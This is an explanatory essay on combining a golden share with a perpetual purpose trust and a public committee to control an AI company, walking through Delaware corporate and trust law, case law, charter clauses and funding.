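# Golden shares and perpetual purpose trusts as mechanisms for public control of an AI company

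## What is the proposal, and what do its terms mean?

A golden share is a company share that has little or no economic value but lets its holder outvote all the other shareholders. A perpetual purpose trust has no time limit and serves a stated purpose instead of named people. In 2023, a group of AI governance researchers suggested combining the two to give the public control of an AI company. The trust would hold the golden share, and a committee of members of the public, chosen by lot or election, would decide how the trust used its vote.

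Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) mention the golden share in a single sentence of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The paper is mainly about whether developers should open-source their most capable models, that is, publish them for anyone to download, change and use. Supporters of open release often argue that it takes control of AI away from a handful of large companies. Seger and colleagues partly agree. They write that open release lets more people build on a model but gives the wider public little influence over how companies develop AI, who may use it and under what rules. They therefore list other ways to spread control. AI companies could consult the public through online platforms or citizens' assemblies. They could also incorporate as public benefit corporations, or set up oversight boards whose members a randomly drawn body might pick from a list of nominees.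 Governments could regulate the companies, or hold a golden share in them "for more direct public control".

The proposal is a suggestion rather than a full plan. The paper has more than twenty authors, and a note on its front page warns that they do not all endorse every claim in it. The paper does not specify what purpose the trust would serve, whether the share would outvote the others on every question or only on some, who counts as a "stakeholder" with a right to elect the committee, or why a company would agree to issue such a share. Much depends on how a lawyer would fill those gaps, because the share and the trust both have settled legal meanings.

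### Who controls a company

The golden share would work through ordinary company law. For an American AI company, that is often the law of Delaware, the state where many large US companies are incorporated.

Shareholders are the people and funds that own the company's shares. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, they elect directors at an annual meeting, and each share carries one vote unless the company's founding document provides otherwise. The directors form the board, which sets the company's long-term strategy, hires and fires the chief executive and other senior managers, and supervises their work. The managers run the business day to day.

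Shareholders do not run the business, according to Open Casebook, a site for free law textbooks. They cannot order a manager to delay a product, and they usually cannot get a court to overrule the board. Under the "business judgment rule", which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls the centrepiece of its corporate law, judges will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, so long as most of them had no conflict of interest. Shareholders can, however, change the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the holders of a majority of the votes can in most cases remove a director at any time, with or without a reason.

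Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, is an example of that power. Thomas (2022), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, recounts how the company, which had a social mission from its founding in 2005, took tens of millions of dollars from venture capital funds and then sold shares to the public in 2015. Two years later, investors complained of poor sales growth. The board dismissed the chief executive and appointed a former eBay executive, and the company disbanded the team that looked after its mission. The share price rose by more than 2,100 per cent over roughly the next four years. Investors did not need to give managers orders to bring about these changes, because the board already depended on their votes.

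A company's founding document is its charter, formally called the "certificate of incorporation" in Delaware. It binds the directors and shareholders and sets the rights of each class of shares. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* requires the board to propose most amendments before the shareholders vote on them. If an amendment would harm the rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately. So even a shareholder with nearly all the votes could not rewrite the charter alone, but could elect directors willing to propose the change.

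A share class is a group of shares with the same voting and economic rights. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* allows a company to create several classes and give each one full, limited or no voting rights. A golden share is its own class, typically containing a single share.

Lawyers also use "golden share" for a weaker instrument than the one Seger and colleagues have in mind. In the "golden share model" that Thomas analyses, managers hold all the ordinary votes, investors hold all the economic rights, and an independent foundation holds a share that can block a sale of the company or a change to its social mission. Because the foundation cannot initiate anything, "veto share" is a clearer name for what it holds. If the share that Seger and colleagues describe really could outvote all the others on every matter, its holder could choose the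 directors, and through them the managers, against the wishes of every investor.

A public benefit corporation, the milder option on their list, does not change who holds the votes. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This gives directors legal room to put something ahead of profit, but the public cannot make them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the stated benefit. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its own rules require more. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over how directors strike the balance. If the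 company trades on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A trust with one nominal share would fall far short of either figure, so it would have to rely on its vote unless other shareholders joined its lawsuit.

### What a trust is

A trust is a relationship between people, unlike a company, which is a legal person that can own property and sign contracts. HMRC's *TSEM6232*, a page from the British tax authority's manual, sets out the roles in a trust. The settlor provides the property, and the trustees hold it in their own names for the benefit of the beneficiaries, on the terms of the trust. If a woman leaves money in trust for her grandson's education, she is the settlor, her solicitor might be the trustee, and the grandson is the beneficiary. The solicitor has legal title to the money but may spend it only on the grandson's education.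 If the solicitor spends it on something else, the grandson can go to court. HMRC's *STSM081020* gives a working definition of a trust as an obligation on the trustee, with the courts protecting the beneficiary's interests.

The trustees of a purpose trust must use its property to achieve a purpose, such as keeping a newspaper independent, and nobody in particular has a claim on that property. "Non-charitable" means that the purpose need not be one that charity law recognises, and "perpetual" means that the trust has no end date. Because there is no beneficiary to take the trustees to court if they depart from the purpose, someone else, called an enforcer, needs the power to do so.

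Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has already combined a share with a purpose trust, though without a committee of the public. It created a special class of stock for a trust under Delaware law. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the trustees' right to elect directors was to grow from one of five seats to a majority of the board.

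### Share, trust and committee

Each layer of the proposal makes up for a weakness in the others, which is easiest to see by removing one layer at a time.

The share turns the committee's conclusion into votes at a shareholders' meeting, and those votes decide who sits on the board. Without the share, the committee would be an advisory panel whose report the board could ignore.

Without the trust, someone would have to own the share outright. An owner can ordinarily sell a share, give it away, lose it to creditors or leave it to an heir, and this one would be very valuable to a buyer because it carries the deciding vote in an AI company. The committee members would also be poor owners because they would change every few years. Trustees can hold the share through those changes, under a legal duty to use it only for the stated purpose. The trust is called "perpetual" because this arrangement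 is meant to last indefinitely, but whether it does depends on the trust agreement and the people who can enforce it.

If the committee were removed instead, the trustees would decide for themselves how to vote. They might vote well, but the final say over the company would have moved from a few directors to a few trustees, and the public would have chosen neither group. The committee is meant to make whoever holds that power representative. Seger and colleagues offer two ways to do this, election by stakeholders or sortition, which means choosing members by lot, usually in proportions that match the population by age, sex, region and so on.

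The least clear part of the design is how the committee relates to the trust. Under Delaware law, trustees vote the shares they hold in trust. Seger and colleagues write that the committee would govern the trust, which could mean that its members are the trustees, with all the legal duties and personal liability of that office. It could also mean that professional trustees hold the share and must vote as the committee instructs. The second version is easier to picture with a committee of ordinary citizens, but it works only if the trust agreement binds the trustees to follow instructions, and it raises the question of what they should do when an instruction seems to contradict the trust's purpose.

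### Control, profits and regulation

An ordinary share combines a vote with a claim on the company's profits. A golden share carries almost nothing except the vote, so a public that held one could direct a company without receiving any of its profits. The public can also share in the profits without gaining a say in what AI firms build, through taxes or through a pledge by the firms to give away part of any enormous windfall. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of "democratising AI": wider use of it, wider participation in building it, a wider spread of its profits, and wider influence over decisions about it.

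Much of the American debate in 2026 has been about the profits. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would claim half of every "systemically important" AI company and make annual payments to every American. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving 5 per cent of leading AI companies to US sovereign funds. Both proposals involve equity stakes, meaning ordinary ownership of part of a company's value. An equity stake may come with votes, and a large one can bring control, but a 5 per cent holder with ordinary votes can be outvoted on every decision.

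Public control also differs from government control. If a government held the golden share itself, ministers or officials would direct it, and a new administration could change how it was used. The committee would stand outside the state. It could also represent people whom no single government does. In *Democratising AI*, Seger and colleagues imagine drawing a representative group from a whole affected region, or even from the world. The golden share suggestion appears among ways to reduce "corporate or autocratic control", so it concerns governments as well as companies.

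Regulation controls companies from outside, through general rules. A legislature can require every AI company in its territory to get permission before releasing a powerful model, and can fine those that do not, but it seldom chooses a company's chief executive. A golden share gives its holder power inside one company, so the holder could replace the board over a decision that broke no law. But the share would have no effect on the company's competitors, who could continue doing whatever the committee had voted to stop. Seger and colleagues list regulation alongside the golden share and do not suggest that either could replace the other.

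### The case for a binding public vote

Advocates begin by pointing out that a few companies decide what their AI models will refuse to do, how much risk is acceptable before a release, and who gets access. These decisions affect people who are neither customers nor shareholders. In *Democratising AI*, Seger and colleagues describe the large AI labs as "unelected entities" that mainly serve their own and their shareholders' interests. They also warn that competition may push a company into rash choices it would otherwise avoid. Their example is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they attribute largely to cost-cutting decisions at BP. The comparison is loose, and citizens with a vote over BP's board might well have missed the same warning signs, but the spill does show how a company's attempts to save money can harm people outside it.

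The second part of the argument is that a fair procedure can produce legitimacy, whether or not the public makes better choices. *Democratising AI* defines legitimacy as general acceptance, even among those who dislike the result, that the decision-making was fair and well considered. This matters because people disagree about how cautious AI companies should be and whose values their products should reflect, and expertise will not settle all of these disagreements.

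AI companies have already tried consulting the public. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) lists efforts by Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Anthropic's, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system to follow. The company trained a research model on the results, and later used one of the clauses in training a model that it released. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) gives a harsher account, in which the company's researchers showed that public input works and its product side ignored them. "Ignored" is a little too strong if one clause was used, but Anthropic alone decided to use one rather than all of them, and the participants had no means of objecting.

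Ovadya and colleagues built a scale for this difference, from level 0, where the company decides everything, to level 5. At level 1 the public's conclusions are only advisory. At level 2 they take effect unless the company uses a set procedure to amend or veto them. From level 3 up, they are binding. At level 4 a binding process starts automatically when a condition is met, such as a plan to release a new model, and at level 5 the democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes. Anthropic's exercise fits level 1. A committee with a golden share would start at level 3, at least for the matters on which shareholders vote, and could reach a higher level if it could call a vote without the company asking.

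The same authors think companies have selfish reasons to give up some power in this way, because a democratic process burdens them much less than rushing to comply with new regulation, a forced break-up or a collapse in public trust. They are also wary of moving up the scale too fast. If the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate them, a binding process commits the company to a poor decision that it could have ignored under an advisory one.

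## How can one share outvote all the others?

A Delaware charter can give a single share hundreds of millions of votes. When Bumble, a dating-app company, went public in 2021, it issued one such share to its founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, and another to its largest outside investor, Blackstone. Neither share has any claim on the company's profits. By 2023, Herd's share carried about 250 million votes and Blackstone's about 344 million. With the extra votes on their ordinary shares, the two held 92.2 per cent of the votes in a company that had raised more than $2 billion from the public.

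In *Colon v. Bumble, Inc.*, a public shareholder argued that a share's votes could not depend on who owned it. Laster (2023), a judge of the Delaware court that hears company disputes, rejected the claim. He reasoned that a charter can set votes by a formula instead of a fixed number, as long as the same formula applies to every share in the class. Delaware courts had already accepted formulas that gave large holders fewer votes per share, or that gave ten votes to each share its owner had held for three years.

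The votes on Bumble's two shares tracked money that Herd and Blackstone had invested elsewhere in the corporate structure, and most of those votes disappear seven years after the company's stock market debut, or sooner if the pair's stake shrinks enough. A golden share's votes, by contrast, would be permanent and have no investment behind them. Laster's reasoning about formulas does not depend on that difference, though investors might care about it a great deal. The ruling also suggests a useful safeguard. A charter could give the golden share its votes only while the trust owns it, so anyone who bought or seized it would get almost nothing.

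### How a charter creates the share

Section 102 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a charter to list each class of shares, the number of shares in it and any special rights they carry. A company can include a golden share in its charter when it is founded or add one later by amending the charter. Some charters also give the board what lawyers call "blank check authority" to define new classes, so the board could create the share without asking the shareholders.

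Under section 151 of the Delaware Code, the votes of a class may depend on facts outside the charter, including a decision by any person or body, if the charter clearly explains how. A golden share's votes could rise automatically whenever the company issued new shares. They could also stay at zero until a named body, such as a safety regulator, found that one of the company's models was dangerous. The number of shares in a class cannot vary in this way, so the golden share must gain votes to keep its voting power as the company issues other shares.

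Under section 212 of the Delaware Code, if a charter departs from one vote per share, every statutory reference to a majority of the shares means a majority of the votes. The quorum, the minimum attendance that makes a meeting valid, is also counted in votes and is normally a majority. A trust with 50.1 per cent of the votes could therefore form a quorum alone, and the other shareholders could not ordinarily hold a valid meeting without it. The exception is an annual meeting that a court has ordered because the company failed to hold one, where the shareholders who attend form a quorum, however few votes they hold.

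Section 242 of the Delaware Code gives a class of shares a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm it, even if the charter gives the class no other voting rights. When the class consists of one share, the trustee who holds it can block such an amendment alone. If a charter requires a larger majority than the statute does for some decision, only that larger majority can repeal the requirement.

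### Votes are not orders

Even with 99 per cent of the votes, the trust would have no right to run the company, because section 141 of the Delaware Code leaves management to the board. The trust could replace directors who ignored the committee, but perhaps not quickly. Only the board can call a special meeting unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) let shareholders call one. If shareholders also have no right to act by written consent, the trust might have to wait for the next annual meeting.

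A charter can also give some of the board's powers to someone else. An AI company could give the committee the final decision on releasing a new model. But the statute transfers the board's duties along with its powers, so committee members would take on directors' legal obligations for that decision, which a panel of citizens might not want.

Since 2024, Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code has also allowed a company to promise a current or future shareholder by contract not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of a named person or body. A company could promise the trust not to train any model above a certain size without the committee's approval. The section does not require a shareholder vote, and the board decides what the company should receive in return.

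A contract with the company is probably the easiest way to give the committee a say over a specific decision, but it is weaker than a charter clause. The company does not have to honour any term that conflicts with its charter, or that would be unlawful if the charter contained it. The trust would also have only the ordinary remedies for breach of contract. If a court awarded damages instead of ordering the company to keep its promise, a trust with no economic stake would struggle to prove a financial loss.

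### Three designs

A veto share lets its holder block decisions listed in the company's charter, such as selling the company or changing its mission, but gives no say in ordinary business. The US government's share in U.S. Steel is mainly of this kind. Thomas studied the corporate filings of American companies with veto shares and concludes that Delaware law permits such shares, although some of the usual terms need adjusting to be safe in court. Issuing new shares does not weaken a veto. But the holder cannot block a decision that is missing from the list, and cannot make an AI company act, for example by testing a model or dismissing a reckless chief executive.

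The second design lets the share's holder elect and remove most of the directors, as Anthropic's trust can. Section 141 allows a charter to reserve board seats for one class of shares, and normally only that class can remove those directors without cause. The charter can also give them extra votes. On a board of nine, one trust-appointed director with nine votes would outvote the other eight, who have one each. Issuing new shares does not dilute this right either, but enlarging the board might. If the trust elects three of five directors and the number of other seats then grows from two to six, the trust loses its majority.

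The committee's directors must also act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, and they may conclude in good faith that the committee is wrong. The committee could then replace them, but it could not lawfully require them to follow its judgment instead of their own.

The floating majority is closest to what Seger and colleagues describe. The share carries however many votes it needs to stay just above half of the total. Its holder can normally fill every seat on the board. If the charter allows cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind a few candidates, the other shareholders could still win four seats on a board of nine. The holder can also block any merger and change the bylaws, but only the board can start a merger or a charter amendment.

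### How many votes the share needs

Suppose that all the other shares together carry *N* votes and the golden share carries *x*. Its fraction of the total is *x* / (*N* + *x*). If the charter is to hold that fraction at *p*, then

*x* = *pN* / (1 − *p*)

If all other shares carry 1,000 million votes in total, the golden share needs 0.501 × 1,000 / 0.499, or about 1,004 million votes, to hold 50.1 per cent of the vote. If the company later issues shares carrying another 500 million votes, the golden share keeps that percentage only if the charter contains the formula rather than just the original number.

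| | Other votes | Golden share's votes | Golden share's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 million | 1,004 million | 50.1% |
| After the new issue, floating share | 1,500 million | 1,506 million | 50.1% |
| After the new issue, fixed share | 1,500 million | 1,004 million | 40.1% |

The fixed share would lose its majority long before that, after about 4 million new votes, an increase of less than half of one per cent. A company that pays its staff partly in shares could issue that many without intending to weaken the trust.

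The formula works for only one share. If a company gave a founder a second share with a right to 50.1 per cent of the vote, no number of votes could satisfy both rights. The charter would have to rule out such a second share, and *N* would have to include every vote that anyone else could cast.

A bare majority is also too small for some decisions. Section 102 lets a charter require a higher threshold, such as two-thirds. The example has 2,004 million votes in total, so a two-thirds resolution needs 1,336 million. The other shareholders have only 1,000 million, so they cannot pass it if the trust objects. The trust can block the resolution with its 1,004 million votes, but it needs another 332 million, about a third of everyone else's votes, to pass it. To pass it alone, the trust would need two-thirds of all the votes, which by the same formula means 2,000 million against the others' 1,000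 million.

Many small shareholders never vote, so the trust would often hold a larger share of the votes cast than these figures suggest. If only 700 million of the other votes were cast, the trust's 1,004 million would be 59 per cent of the total. Low turnout would help the trust on most ordinary resolutions, but not on mergers and most charter amendments, which require a majority of all votes that could be cast.

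### What the other shareholders can still stop

Ordinary shareholders have the same class protection as the trust, and the golden share's votes don't count in their separate ballot. The trust could dismiss the whole board, but it could not, for example, remove the ordinary shares' remaining votes over their owners' objections.

Stock exchange rules also limit when a company can create such a share. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both forbid a listed company to disproportionately reduce or restrict the votes of its existing public shareholders. Issuing a new share with enormous voting power is a standard example of a breach. The exchange can then delist the company, which is a severe penalty even though the share might remain valid in Delaware. Bumble created its special shares when it went public, so they did not reduce the votes of existing public shareholders. An AI company that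 wanted a floating golden share would also have to create it by the time it went public. A narrow veto would probably be easier to add later because it doesn't change anyone's votes.

### The duties that come with control

Ordinary shareholders may vote as selfishly or whimsically as they like. Delaware judges had given conflicting answers on whether a controlling shareholder may do the same, and Laster (2024) tried to settle the question in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*. The investor Edward Lampert controlled a retailer with one loss-making business and one that had just become profitable. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the first and keep the second, and valued this plan at up to $9.58 a share. Lampert thought the liquidation would destroy value. He used his votes to change the bylaws so that the board would have to approve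 the plan twice, thirty business days apart. He also removed two of the directors behind it.

Laster held that a controlling shareholder has no enforceable duty when it votes against a change or declines to vote. When it votes to change the status quo, it must not harm the company or the other shareholders intentionally or through gross negligence. Directors have a heavier duty to actively promote the company's interests. Because Lampert had intervened in a board decision while he had business dealings with the company, he also had to show that he had a proper aim and used reasonable means, which he did. But Laster awarded the other shareholders about $18.3 million plus interest because Lampert later bought them out at an unfair price.

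A committee of the public could use a bylaw like Lampert's to require an AI company's board to vote twice, some weeks apart, before releasing a powerful model. That would give the committee time to replace the directors if it disagreed. The committee would have a harder case in court, though. Lampert won largely because he believed, correctly in Laster's view, that the directors' plan would not bring in what they hoped. A committee that removed directors to stop a dangerous but profitable release would know that it was costing shareholders money, and Laster did not have to decide whether that would count as harming them on purpose. The committee's position would be better if the company were a public benefit corporation, because its directors would already have to weigh other interests against profit. The law firm Dechert notes in *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and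 Standard of Review* that the decision also left open how strictly a court would judge a controlling shareholder who made changes on a "clear day", with no dispute under way.

In 2025, Delaware's legislature amended section 144 of the Delaware Code through a law known as SB 21. A controlling shareholder no longer has to pay damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but can still owe them for disloyalty, bad faith, deliberate misconduct or an improper personal benefit. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They should reassure trustees, who might otherwise face ruinous damages for an honest mistake.

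SB 21 also defines controlling shareholders, who include anyone with a majority of the votes or the right to choose a majority of the board. A trust with a floating share or a board-electing share would qualify even if it had invested nothing, while one with only a short list of vetoes would not. The company would need to take care over deals with a controlling trust, which could include paying the committee's running costs. The safest course would be to have a committee of at least two directors with no interest in the matter approve the payment.

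Under the amendments, judges can still block devices meant to prevent a takeover or a change of board. A golden share is such a device, so a board that created one during a takeover fight could expect a lawsuit.

### Ways round the share

Managers or investors who could not outvote the trust might try to move the business beyond its reach. Under section 271 of the Delaware Code, shareholders must approve a sale of all or nearly all of the company's assets. Unless the charter requires it, they do not have to approve a transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary. If an AI company moved its models and computers into such a subsidiary, the parent company's board, not the trust, would vote the subsidiary's shares and choose its directors. A sale of the subsidiary's assets would still count as a sale by the parent as long as the parent owned the whole subsidiary. If the subsidiary sold even a small stake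 in itself to an outsider, it would no longer fit the statutory definition, and the parent's shareholders would seem to lose their vote on a sale of its assets.

Debt can also let a board avoid a shareholder vote, because the board can pledge the company's assets to a lender without one. Stradley Ronon's *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law* describes a case in which the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let Stream TV, a failing company, sell its assets without a shareholder vote. The legislature then amended section 272 in 2023 so that shareholders get no vote when a lender seizes and sells pledged assets, or when the board instead agrees to certain sales that reduce the debt. A newer charter clause that requires shareholder consent to asset sales does not cover these cases unless it expressly mentions them.

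Mergers are the greatest threat to a veto share. Under section 251 of the Delaware Code, a merger agreement can rewrite the whole charter and cancel or convert existing shares. The agreement needs approval from the board and a majority of the votes, but the section does not require the separate class vote that protects a share against an ordinary charter amendment. A share with a floating majority could defeat the merger, but a veto share with no general votes could be eliminated unless the charter gave its holder a say over mergers. Smaller mergers can dilute a share with a fixed number of votes. If the company survives the merger with its charter unchanged, its board can issue new shares equal to up to a fifth of the existing common stock without a shareholder vote. In the earlier example, that would cut the fixed share's voting power from 50.1 per cent to about 46 per cent.

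Section 266 also allows a Delaware company to convert into a company under another state's law, or into another type of business, with the approval of its board and a majority of the votes. Its shares can be exchanged or cancelled in the conversion. If the company was incorporated before August 2022, a charter clause that restricts mergers generally restricts conversions too. In newer companies, which include many AI start-ups, the charter has to mention conversions specifically to restrict them.

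A lawyer drafting the charter for the trust would therefore want at least the following clauses.

| Way round the share | Clause that closes it |
|---|---|
| Issuing new votes | A formula that counts every vote anyone else can cast; no new class with special votes without the trust's consent |
| Enlarging the board or working through its committees | The trust elects a majority of however many directors there are, and they hold a majority of votes on each committee |
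| Making directors hard to remove | One-year terms; the trust can remove its directors at any time without a reason and fill the vacancies |
| Avoiding a vote | The trust can call a special meeting and act by written consent |
| Moving assets to a subsidiary | The trust's consent to large transfers and exclusive licences, and to any sale of shares in a subsidiary; its rights over the board extend to important subsidiaries |
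| Pledging the models to a lender | The trust's consent to the pledge; an express reference to the sales that section 272 exempts |
| Merging | The trust's consent to any merger, and to any change in the share's rights "by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise" |
| Leaving Delaware or changing legal form | The trust's consent to any conversion or move, named separately from mergers |
| Dissolving the company and starting again | The trust's consent to dissolution and to the sale of the remaining assets |
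| Buying back or converting the share | The company can never redeem or convert it |
| Getting the share into friendlier hands | Its special votes lapse if anyone except the trust owns it |
| Repealing these clauses | The trust's separate consent to any amendment that touches them |

Most of these clauses require the trust's consent, and the rest depend on the trust using its powers or keeping its share. They would protect against a hostile board or an impatient investor, but not against trustees who agreed to whatever the company asked.

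## How can a trust serve a purpose for ever, and who enforces it?

Protection against compliant trustees has to come from trust law. For most of that law's history, courts would not have enforced a perpetual purpose trust, because nobody could sue the trustees and the trust had no end.

### The two old obstacles

Ann Cracherode, an Englishwoman who died in 1802, left about £30,000 to the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her cousins challenged the gift in *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, and the bishop lost twice. Sir William Grant, the first judge, held that a non-charitable trust needs "somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance". Lord Eldon, who heard the appeal in 1805, stressed that a court must be able to tell whether a trustee is carrying out the trust. The word "benevolence" was too vague for a court to do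 that.

Lawyers call Grant's requirement the beneficiary principle. Charitable trusts are exempt because a public official, usually the attorney general, can sue on the public's behalf. Judges also made small exceptions for trusts to look after animals, tend graves or pay for masses. In the United States these were often only "honorary" trusts (Gary, 2025, *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*). A court might let the trustee carry out the dead person's wishes, but nobody could compel the trustee to do so. If the trustee did not follow the instructions, the people entitled to the dead person's estate could ask a court to give them the property. Trustees who held a golden share on those terms might lose it if they ignored the committee, but nobody could make them vote as the committee wished.

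The other obstacle was the rule against perpetuities, which stops people from controlling property indefinitely after they have given it away. Its traditional limit is the lifetime of someone alive when the trust begins, plus 21 years. Strictly, the rule governs how long it can take before someone's right to the property becomes certain, but courts applied the same period to purpose trusts. A trust with no human beneficiaries often had no lifetime to measure by, so it could last only 21 years.

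### How statutes removed them

Section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, makes purpose trusts enforceable. The person who creates the trust can name an enforcer, and a court can appoint one if there is none. The suggested time limit is 21 years, but each state can choose its own. Montana keeps the 21 years (Montana Code Annotated, *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, 2023), while Arizona allows 90 (Arizona Legislature, *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*). Wyoming has no common-law limit (Wyoming Statutes, *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*).

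Section 409 also lets a court remove any property that the purpose does not need. Its drafters had graves and small gifts in mind. A court used a similar power to cut Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog to $2 million. Gary notes that this power makes business owners nervous. A judge could hardly reduce a single golden share, but could reduce an endowment that paid for the committee.

Delaware's version, section 3556, has no time limit and gives courts no such power. It accepts any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment". The state has also abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts that hold company shares. But the section contains few instructions for running a trust, so lawyers must write most of the rules.

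Organically Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor, set up its trust in Delaware because Oregon's purpose trusts could then last only 90 years. In 2019 Oregon passed a statute, co-drafted by Gary, that created the "stewardship trust" for trusts that own all or part of a business. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Stewardship trust*, a committee directs the trustee and an enforcer monitors both. An Illinois state senator introduced a similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0264* (2025).

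| | Uniform Trust Code, section 409 | Delaware, section 3556 | Oregon stewardship trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest life | 21 years, or a limit the state chooses | No limit | No limit, if the trust's terms make it perpetual |
| Enforcer | The trust names one, or a court can appoint one | The same, but the trust can also give one person the sole right to sue | Required; a court must fill the post if it is empty |
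| Committee | Optional | Optional | At least three members |
| Court's power to remove surplus property | Yes | No | No |

Oregon's structure is very close to the one Seger and colleagues sketched. An AI company could use it even if incorporated in Delaware. It could also create a Delaware trust and copy Oregon's rules into the agreement, because Delaware lets a trust agreement change almost any rule of trust law. Under the Delaware Code's *Effect of provisions of instrument* (2025), the main exception is that an agreement cannot excuse wilful misconduct.

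### Writing the purpose clause

The purpose clause tells the committee what its votes are for, and it gives a judge something to compare those votes with. A clause for an AI company might read:

> The Trustee shall hold the Golden Share and vote it as the Committee directs, to keep low the risk that the Company's AI systems cause death, serious injury or a lasting loss of human control, and to give the public the deciding voice where reducing that risk would cost the Company money. Before directing a vote, the Committee shall obtain a written assessment of the risk from a person independent of the Company and publish its reasons. It shall consider the Company's need to stay in business. Nobody shall use the Golden Share for private gain or to help a government, party or candidate. "AI systems" includes any later technology that does similar work.

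The clause leaves the hardest question, how low the risk should be, to the committee, and a judge would probably not want to answer it either. The easiest part of the clause to enforce would be the committee's duties to obtain an independent assessment, publish its reasons and not take money for its vote, because a judge can easily find out whether it met them.

Suppose the clause said only that the trust existed "to ensure that AI benefits humanity". The committee could vote to release a model early because it might help cure diseases, or to delay it because it might help someone make a weapon. Either vote would fit the purpose, as would nearly any other. Lord Eldon had the same difficulty with the bishop's "benevolence". Delaware would probably treat the trust as valid, since its purpose is not impossible, but an enforcer would struggle to show that the trustees had ever departed from it.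 Anthropic's trust also has a broad purpose. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trustees must see that the company combines profit with developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and with the interests of people it affects.

A narrow clause fails because it leaves out some dangers. The trust might exist "to prevent the release of any language model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power until an outside laboratory has tested it". This would be easy to enforce at first. But developers might learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the company might use a model internally for months without releasing it, or thieves might steal one. If the committee voted to replace the board over any of these problems, the company could argue that the trustees had gone beyond the trust's purpose.

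A court could not easily fix the narrow clause. Delaware judges may change a trust's purpose only if that purpose becomes unconstitutional or if the trust would otherwise no longer serve any purpose. A clause that still applied to one old-fashioned model a year would arguably still serve a purpose.

### Trustee, committee and enforcer

Oregon's statute has a workable rule for committee instructions that conflict with the trust's purpose. The trustee must follow an instruction unless it is "manifestly contrary" to the trust's terms, or the trustee knows that it would be a serious breach of duty. The trustee would have to vote for the committee's choice of director even if the trustee thought that person second-rate, but would have to refuse if the trustee knew that committee members had sold their votes to a bidder for the company. Trustees are liable only for wilful misconduct, so fear of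 personal liability gives them little reason to overrule the committee.

Committee members face more legal risk. In Oregon, each member is a fiduciary, with a legal duty to put the trust's purpose before personal interests. In Delaware, the rules on breach of trust cover anyone who directs a trustee, so a committee member chosen by lot from the public could be sued. A Delaware trust agreement could lower the standard of care for such members and have the trust pay their legal costs, as long as they had not deliberately done wrong.

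The enforcer's job is to object. Oregon bars the enforcer from also being a trustee or committee member, and gives the enforcer the same rights to information as a beneficiary. But unless the agreement provides otherwise, the committee can dismiss the enforcer without giving a reason. Gary suggests that many trusts should at least have a separate process for choosing the successor. A trust that controlled an AI company should probably go further and allow only a court to dismiss the enforcer. The company should not choose the enforcer either, because it would often prefer someone who would never sue.

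The agreement must also provide for people who resign, die or stop responding. Under a Delaware rule change in July 2026, beneficiaries can fill a vacant post by unanimous consent if the agreement has no workable way to fill it, according to the law firm Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026). A pure purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its agreement needs a list of substitutes for each post, ending with the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company and trust disputes. The agreement should also avoid having exactly two trustees, because under the 2026 law two must act unanimously unless the agreement provides otherwise, while three can act by majority.

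A judge may be able to remove the committee under the same law. It extends the rules on trust "officeholders" to anyone who can appoint or dismiss a trustee, and a committee might well have that power. The Delaware Code lets the Court of Chancery remove an officeholder for breach of trust, unfitness, or hostility towards other officeholders that threatens the running of the trust. A committee that was merely stubborn might have to defend itself against a claim of hostility.

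### Money, tax and disclosure

A golden share pays no dividends, so the trust would need another source of income. If the company paid the bills each year, it could punish an uncooperative committee by paying late or arguing over the budget. An endowment would be safer. If the committee, trustee and enforcer together cost $2 million a year, and the trust could safely spend 4 per cent of its endowment annually after tax, it would need an endowment of $50 million. The enforcer should have a separate fund, because a lawsuit against the committee would otherwise depend on money that the committee controlled.

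Tax would fall mainly on the endowment, because the golden share itself would earn no taxable income. Trusts reach the top rate of US income tax at a much lower income than individuals do. According to Gary, the 37 per cent rate for trusts began at $12,750 of income in 2019. Donors to the trust would get no charitable deduction and might owe gift tax, so supporting it would cost them more than supporting a charity.

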